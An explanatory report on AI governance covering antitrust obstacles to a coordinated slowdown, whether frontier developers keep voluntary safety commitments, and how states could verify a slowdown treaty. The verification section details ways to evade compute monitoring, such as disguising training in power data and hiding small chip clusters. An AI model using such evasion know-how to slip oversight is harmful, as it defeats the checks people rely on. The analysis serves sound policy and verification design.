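Developers could still argue that shared safety tests help competition, because customers can compare products and buy them with more confidence. But the main reason for pacing is to protect everyone from a disaster, including people who never use AI, and that argument is much closer to the one the engineers made.

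Cooperation on safety can also make products less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of having conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The government said the companies had used their joint research programme to agree on when to install new devices, so that none would have to compete with a cleaner car. They settled the same year without admitting guilt. AI developers that agreed on a common standard for monitoring their agents might likewise lose interest in exceeding it.

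### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States and argue that an agreed slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961.

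The subscribers want treble damages, which are three times their losses, and a court order against the slowdown. Suppose 50 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year. Their losses would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. Any one of the companies might have to pay the whole amount, because each member of a conspiracy is liable for all the harm and can't make the others pay a share.

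The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses (Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers treat Amodei's essay of September 12 as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

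A developer can agree with an essay without agreeing to a plan. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Every AI developer likewise has its own reasons to fear an agent that attacks other companies, and neither Altman's reply nor Musk's named a date or a limit. Altman firmly promised only to admit evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow development.

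An older case helps the subscribers more. In 1939 the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired after a cinema operator sent them all the same letter proposing restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The letter named every recipient, so each distributor knew the others had the same proposal, and they then acted alike. The Court didn't require proof that they had talked to each other. The AI companies did talk, although they may have discussed only tests and incidents. If the judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers can demand the records of those meetings.

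The subscribers also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The inference is weak because a company that wanted to obey the law would also request one. If courts accepted it, they would discourage companies from requesting waivers.

The Associated Press reported that none of the four companies immediately commented on the suit. A judge will probably first have to decide whether to dismiss it, which can take months. Until then, the companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about meetings between the companies.

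A promise to slow down only if rivals do too would do the most to calm a race, but it is particularly risky under antitrust law. Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models is lawful because a company may slow down on its own. If Anthropic instead promised to wait only if OpenAI did, it would be protected from being overtaken. But the promise would look like an offer, and if OpenAI also waited, a court might conclude that the two had made a deal.

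### From incident reports to capability limits

The legal risk depends mostly on how far an agreement restricts what each company may build or sell. These ratings are rough, since no court has ruled on most of these forms of cooperation in AI:

| Form of cooperation | Risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on past incidents | Low | Revealing launch dates or plans for unreleased models |
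| Common tests | Low | Refusing to deal with companies that fail, or designing the tests to exclude a rival |
| Joint safety research | Low | Promising not to do better research alone |
| Agreed release delays | High | Making models wait even after they pass their tests |
| Agreed limits on capability | Highest | Letting the companies set the limit themselves, with no government role |

Suppose several developers write a common test of whether an agent can escape from a locked environment. If each publishes its score and decides for itself what to release, customers learn something useful and competition probably improves. If the developers agree that nobody will release a model that fails, they have restricted one another, though they can argue that the rule only keeps defective products off the market. They can't argue that if they agree to wait 30 days whatever the score, because the delay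 also applies to models that pass.

Even a voluntary test needs fair procedures. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court later ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. Developers of open models have reason to fear being shut out in a similar way if their largest competitors write the tests.

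The Frontier Model Forum already organises much of the low-risk cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It supports safety research and helps members compare methods. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year and published the results.

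The Forum shows that developers can work together on safety without an exemption, but also that such cooperation does little to restrict them. Its founders took 20 months to reach an agreement on sharing information, and it can't stop a member from releasing a model. A body like the one Hassabis proposes, with tests that companies have to pass, would have more influence over release dates and need a firmer legal basis.

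### Five ways to get permission

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. The available routes differ in how much protection they give and how closely the government watches.

The easiest option for rival developers is to ask the antitrust agencies whether they would challenge a plan to cooperate. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department, which may reply with a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. In 2020 both promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within a week. But a letter doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing, and the department can change its mind. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines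 on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Congress has given some protection to joint research and to standards bodies. Under a 1984 law that it later extended, courts have to weigh qualifying projects case by case instead of condemning them outright. If the participants notify the government within 90 days, anyone who sues successfully can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. This would suit a joint laboratory for safety research but not a slowdown, because the law generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the project. For standards, the protection covers the organisation that writes them but not the competing companies that take part.

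The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between competitors if the president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and each agreement expires after five years. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

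That is probably the strongest existing route to an agreed slowdown, since the law is already in place and the government would take part. But officials have mostly used the law to increase production, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to reduce it. This route also depends on having an administration that wants a slowdown, unlike the current one.

A new antitrust exemption could be tailored to AI. Earlier in 2026, senators sought a narrow one in negotiations over the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress had not enacted any such exemption when the subscribers sued, according to their complaint. The main drawback is that exemptions are hard to remove. Congress gave insurers a broad one in 1945 and did not take it away from health insurers until 2021.

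The safest route is a government order. If a regulator makes every developer wait 30 days, the developers haven't agreed to anything with one another. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies still saved money on advertising, but Congress had set the terms and the industry gained no general permission to coordinate. Such a law is hard to pass, and officials could choose a bad limit.

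Encouragement from officials is a much weaker antitrust defence than an order. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, although some federal officials had known about the scheme. The Court held that approval from officials gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it. Trump's signature on the White House Accord therefore wouldn't protect the regular meetings its signatories promised to hold.

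### Is the exemption a ruse?

Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wanted the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Developers can admit evaluators and share tests now, as Altman said, but they can't safely agree on a speed limit, so Amodei's legal concern is justified there. His waiver might not be enough, because it could let companies discuss a limit without letting them adopt one.

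By October the companies seem to have been asking for more, having approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, but the FTC is one of the two agencies that developers would have to ask for guidance.

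In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They would give safety talks a proper structure until Washington has better leadership. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wants Congress to help regulate AI and calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). Critics of an exemption can therefore take the danger from AI seriously and still refuse to let the companies decide how to deal with it.

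It is reasonable to suspect companies that ask for both rules and an antitrust exemption, but the request doesn't prove bad faith, since a sincerely worried company would ask for the same things. The terms of the agreement would be better evidence. A slowdown that binds only the leading companies lets smaller ones catch up. It would protect the leaders if it also bound newcomers, or if the leaders used their meetings to discuss prices and customers.

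American universities offer a useful precedent. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for jointly deciding how much financial aid to offer students. The universities said this left more money for poor students. An appeals court told the trial judge in MIT's case to take the social benefits seriously, so *Professional Engineers* may leave slightly more room for such arguments than it seems to. Congress then passed a temporary exemption for universities that admitted students without regard to their ability to pay, and renewed it until 2022. That year, former students sued a group of universities, claiming that some had favoured rich applicants and so had never qualified for the exemption. By early 2024, ten of the universities had agreed to pay a total of $284 million, while denying wrongdoing.

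The students had a case because the exemption came with a condition, and the exemption ended because Congress had set an expiry date. An exemption for AI could similarly cover only named safety measures, require officials to attend every meeting and lapse after two years. To renew it, developers would have to show Congress what they had done in that time.

*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most who answered opposed even a limited exemption. The most common answer was that special protection wasn't needed, but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that the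 major developers had shown they wouldn't protect the public on their own. The Chamber quoted only seven answers, without names, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

One expert preferred guidance, the popular middle position, to an exemption because agencies can amend it more easily, but thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety. If so, guidance can reassure companies about shared tests and incident reports, but it can't make an agreed slowdown legal. Only Congress, or an administration willing to use the Defense Production Act, could do that.

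### The European Union

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An agreement to make AI safer would have a much better purpose, but it would still restrict technical development.

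The treaty allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. A joint test could plausibly meet these conditions. A cap on capability would be harder to justify, since developers would have to argue that slowing development promotes technical or economic progress.

They would also have to make that judgement themselves, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin points out. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but that is less secure than an exemption.

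An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe, where fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A company could keep releasing finished models in Europe on its old schedule, but postponing a training run would delay the new model everywhere. A European law that set the same limit would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement haven't formed a cartel.

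## Do developers keep voluntary commitments?

Because rivals can't safely agree on a slowdown, frontier developers today are restrained mostly by promises each has made on its own. A developer can fail to honour such a promise by breaking it, rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient, or wording it so loosely from the start that nothing would clearly break it.

### Anthropic's speed when it called for a slowdown

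METR had been studying Anthropic's pace of AI development for a month when Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

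In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. Most of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the team was not unanimous, as Brinsa notes.

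Faster progress on these tasks may not mean faster progress in research. In separate tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speedup, and confidently ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that researchers also need compute for experiments, and that a company whose staff work faster has good reason to give them more of it. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the work researchers get done and the company doubles their experimental compute, progress doubles, but compute accounts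 for 45 per cent of the gain. He puts AI's share of Anthropic's speedup below half. He infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so his estimate is a reason to doubt METR's figure but is not a better measurement.

The share matters because one of Anthropic's commitments depends on it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's July 2026 safety framework sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks it already has. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so neither is plainly wrong. The choice of baseline adds to the doubt, because METR compared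 the past year with an average period, while the framework specifies the fastest one. A developer could nearly always argue that it had not yet reached a threshold like this, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, put METR's estimate next to Amodei's appeal. The estimate doesn't show a broken promise, because about 11 of the 12 months that METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and the essay committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down unilaterally. It does show that Anthropic's development had sped up a lot by the time its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. METR also found that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

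Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have been better evidence of the company's priorities than test scores are.

Outsiders could not have determined from released models whether the acceleration in AI progress would last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. A lasting acceleration looks likely only when the scores of unreleased models are included.

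Anthropic took no checkable step to slow down until November 30, when Amodei announced the postponed training run and the 14-day wait before a new model helps with research. He also proposed that regulators require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). With 180 days between generations, a 60-day wait would slow progress by a quarter, a 90-day wait by a third, and the 14-day wait by 7 per cent. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei proposed for regulation. Amodei says that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. If METR repeated its study in late 2027, it could compare Anthropic's pace before and after the announcement.

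### Perplexity and its rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on their own progress. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers can measure it after pretraining, before they refine the model. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity and has tested its models on its own private code since GPT-3.5.

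GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 gives the correct next word fragment a typical probability of 37 per cent, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47 per cent. This improvement matters more than its size suggests because the model makes such predictions over and over, and making them well takes a good grasp of what the code is for.

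Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain perplexity score until their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee's comment that a limit on perplexity, unlike a cap on compute, also takes account of better training methods. He doubted, however, that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

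Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each company tests on its own code, so a score of 0.8 at one may not mean the same as 0.8 at another. He also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A limit on perplexity would have treated them as equals because they have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

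| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it publishes | Perplexity of its pretrained models | AI's share of research work, oversight of its agents and division of compute |
| What it would limit | How capable a pretrained model may become | How soon a new model may help build the next |
| When developers could continue | When monitoring reaches a milestone | When the wait ends, unless a regulator extends it |

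Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains its three measures, and Kaplan's post added a perplexity curve. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about where to set the limit partly because they fear different things. OpenAI's proposal treats a sufficiently capable model as the danger, however slowly it arrives, but a developer could satisfy its limit while its models redesigned one another every week. Anthropic is more worried that AI will improve itself faster than people can study it, so it wants to limit the speed, though a developer could stay within that limit and still train a model nobody could monitor.

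The companies could make their scores comparable fairly easily. An evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret collection of text and code, and calculate the score per character, since companies divide text into fragments differently. Agreeing on a limit would be harder, because any limit stops the leader first and each company knows roughly where it stands before it negotiates.

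OpenAI also said on November 30 that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals mention no outside verifier. The pause may well have happened as described, but OpenAI's statement is the only evidence rivals have.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, publish reports on what their models could do and encourage outsiders to find flaws. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Like the White House Accord of 2026, the commitments included no penalties for breaking them.

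In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have good security that it hasn't disclosed. The commitment was only to "invest in" cybersecurity, which almost any company with a security team does.

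The commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were much stronger. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

Twelve of the 20 developers had published something by that March. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. This is clearly a broken promise only because xAI had given a date.

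Other cases are harder to judge because the commitments left out details. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible within ten months, and Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI hadn't said how much the team should get each year, so it could claim that the rest was still to come. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its first safety document on the model. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that the first release was experimental. The commitments didn't say whether they covered experimental releases.

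Many of the frameworks that companies did publish are just as vague. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Few companies gave a number for the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability at which they would pause. Without either, nobody can show that a company is developing a model whose risk is "intolerable".

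### Promises to stop, with conditions

The leading developers also changed what they had promised to do if safety work fell behind:

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: no release of a model whose risk remains "high" after safeguards, and no further development if it remains "critical" | April 2025: may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
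| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back a model, or add other protections, if it nears a dangerous capability before safeguards are ready | February 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if capability outruns safety measures | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; a delay if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

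All three companies therefore made their promises depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI limited its change most carefully. Before relaxing a safeguard, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to halt development of a "critical" model until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

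Anthropic went furthest, because it changed the best-known part of its framework, the promise to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The prisoner's dilemma supports this argument, and a promise to slow down if others do can even be better than an unconditional one, provided both sides can check. OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless but doesn't require it to tighten them when a rival is careful. If every developer had such a clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

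Developers have honest reasons to revise a framework, since they wrote the first versions before anyone knew what the models would be like, but the timing of a revision can look bad. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard.

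The February 2026 revision also introduced regular risk reports, which let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasoning as well as its rules. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the section on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic had replaced a firm promise that it might never have kept with a weaker one that outsiders could check. Whether that was an improvement depends on what the company does when a review is unfavourable.

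### What happens after an outsider finds a problem

Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined the public record in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. The paper covers 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent groups since March 2023. The reports contain 1,120 findings about frontier models. Casper and colleagues identified 211 that revealed a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

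The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company in 154 of the 179 cases, or 86 per cent. A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said which finding had prompted it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one led to binding action.

The 86 per cent is not the share of warnings that companies ignored, since a developer may fix a flaw without crediting its finder, or keep quiet because a description would help attackers. But a private fix doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the developer. Companies had promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to report flaws, but had not promised to reply to the reports. A legislature could fill this gap simply by giving companies a deadline for replying to each serious finding, as the FRONTIER Act would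 for reports from licensed verifiers.

### Promises that become law

Defenders of voluntary commitments say that companies try out a practice first and legislators then make it compulsory. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published one in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to do the same, and in 2026 California began requiring large developers to publish and follow one. Legislators could see what a framework looked like and knew that companies were able to write one. Without that precedent, legislators would have found it much harder to design the requirement and get it past the industry's lobbyists.

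Legal requirements that grow out of voluntary commitments can also be repealed. Three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, which made part of the commitments mandatory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the order's compute threshold, so part of the idea remains in state law.

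More seriously, legislators have copied the form of these promises but left out the most demanding part. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework but not to promise to stop, and it lets them weaken the framework as long as they publish the change. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by rewriting a promise than by breaking it, and even less by making a vague one.

Different failures therefore need different rules. Fines deter companies from breaking promises. To discourage developers from rewriting commitments when it suits them, a law could require them to announce any weakening 90 days before it takes effect and hold models already in training to the old version. Vague promises need a named test, a numerical threshold and someone other than the developer to score the results. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress has a number, but the company itself still decides whether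 it has reached it.

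## Can states verify an agreement to slow down?

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want verification, a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement. A company that breaks a safety promise may face a fine, a lawsuit or an embarrassing report from an evaluator, but only other governments can punish a government that secretly breaks a treaty, and they have to detect the violation first.

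Nearly all proposals start with chips, because inspectors can count them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure that chips in known data centres do only permitted work. They compared eight proposals, which focus most on known data centres, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

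### What inspectors could check

| Evidence | What it detects | What it misses | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began | Estimates only |
| Location and power use of data centres | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Workload on declared chips | Whether chips are training a new model | Well-disguised work | Inspectors could start now, but most technical tools need years of work |
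| Reports from staff | Secret projects and the purpose of ordinary-looking work | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Yes, with uncertain results |

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors at a few plants could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

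The chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. China's own production needs separate checks. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026, and counting new ones would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

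Large data centres are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. But a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to conceal it.

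Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can already learn about a data center. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could supply to its computers. It treats water vapour and coloured blurs over the fans as signs that the machines were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, so a foreign government could have had 20 months' warning.

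But the estimate of the campus's computing power, equal to 81,000 H100 chips, has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. An estimate this uncertain couldn't reveal an extra 10,000 chips inside a declared campus. Satellites can help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but can't replace the inspectors.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. A power meter outside the operator's control gives one clue. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm that serving customers doesn't produce. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that it would detect nearly all undisguised training runs. Over a full day, it would also detect most runs that used the best disguise they tested.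 In small experiments, training with that disguise took two to four times as much compute.

The same researchers found that a meter is much worse at measuring how much computing takes place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they calculated from measurements on real chips that in the worst case a meter couldn't rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. Much stricter conditions, including rerunning the declared work, cut this to about 6 per cent. So a meter would be more useful for enforcing a ban on training at a particular site than for enforcing a cap on total computation. It could also raise false alarms, because power data alone can't distinguish AI training from some other jobs, including climate simulation and financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

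Inspectors could ask operators to log what their chips do, then rerun samples of that work in a data centre both countries trust. Operators could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers but would be too slow for training a large model across groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

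If no verification method gives enough assurance, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is crude but easy to check. An agreement to slow down could similarly require each country to idle a fixed share of its chips, although developers might respond by cutting off customers to keep their research going.

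Staff know things that no meter can record, such as why a team has moved to a remote site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and spying. The other three are security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They found that the human layers need little preparation, while states could probably still get round the technical ones. Even weak layers are useful together if they are independent. Six layers that each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation would together have an 88 per cent chance.

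Staff reports are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each person had a 0.5 per cent chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, a project with 500 staff would have a 92 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 staff a 22 per cent chance. AI could weaken this layer of verification by replacing people who might have talked.

### A hidden training run

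Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together they do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. That is a long time to keep a 10-megawatt site secret. But if better methods keep cutting the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the job soon becomes easier to hide:

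| Years of better methods | Operations needed | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 370 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 120 |

After one year, the site could be too small for satellites to identify reliably. After four years, the chips would take up little more space than a shipping container.

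A slowdown in training can work with weaker verification than a halt can. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, could do the original run in about two and a half days at the same efficiency. If an agreement only slowed developers down, the most capable declared models would keep improving, and a government with 10,000 hidden chips would struggle to keep up with them. Under a halt, the declared models would stop improving, and models trained on smaller and smaller hidden clusters could overtake them.

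This advantage doesn't extend to limits on recursive self-improvement, because AI agents can do much of the restricted research on chips that are officially used to run existing models.

Governments could keep the compute requirement from falling only by limiting research into better methods, which is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Chips have serial numbers and need electricity, but researchers can carry ideas across borders in their heads. They can also test many ideas in experiments far too small to break a compute limit. Work that makes a permitted model cheaper to run may also make a forbidden one easier to train, so inspectors would have to judge the work's purpose. METR's staff couldn't agree on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research even with close access to the company, and inspectors in a rival country could expect less help.

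### Uranium, missiles and germs

Earlier arms agreements give some idea of how inspection works when governments don't trust each other.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Missiles and launchers | Nothing |
| Where they can go | Declared sites, and some others in countries that accept extra inspections | Missile bases, destruction sites and factory gates | Nowhere |
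| Result | Few countries have built bombs, but Iraq and North Korea cheated | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, but the treaty ended in 2019 | The Soviet Union secretly violated it until its collapse |

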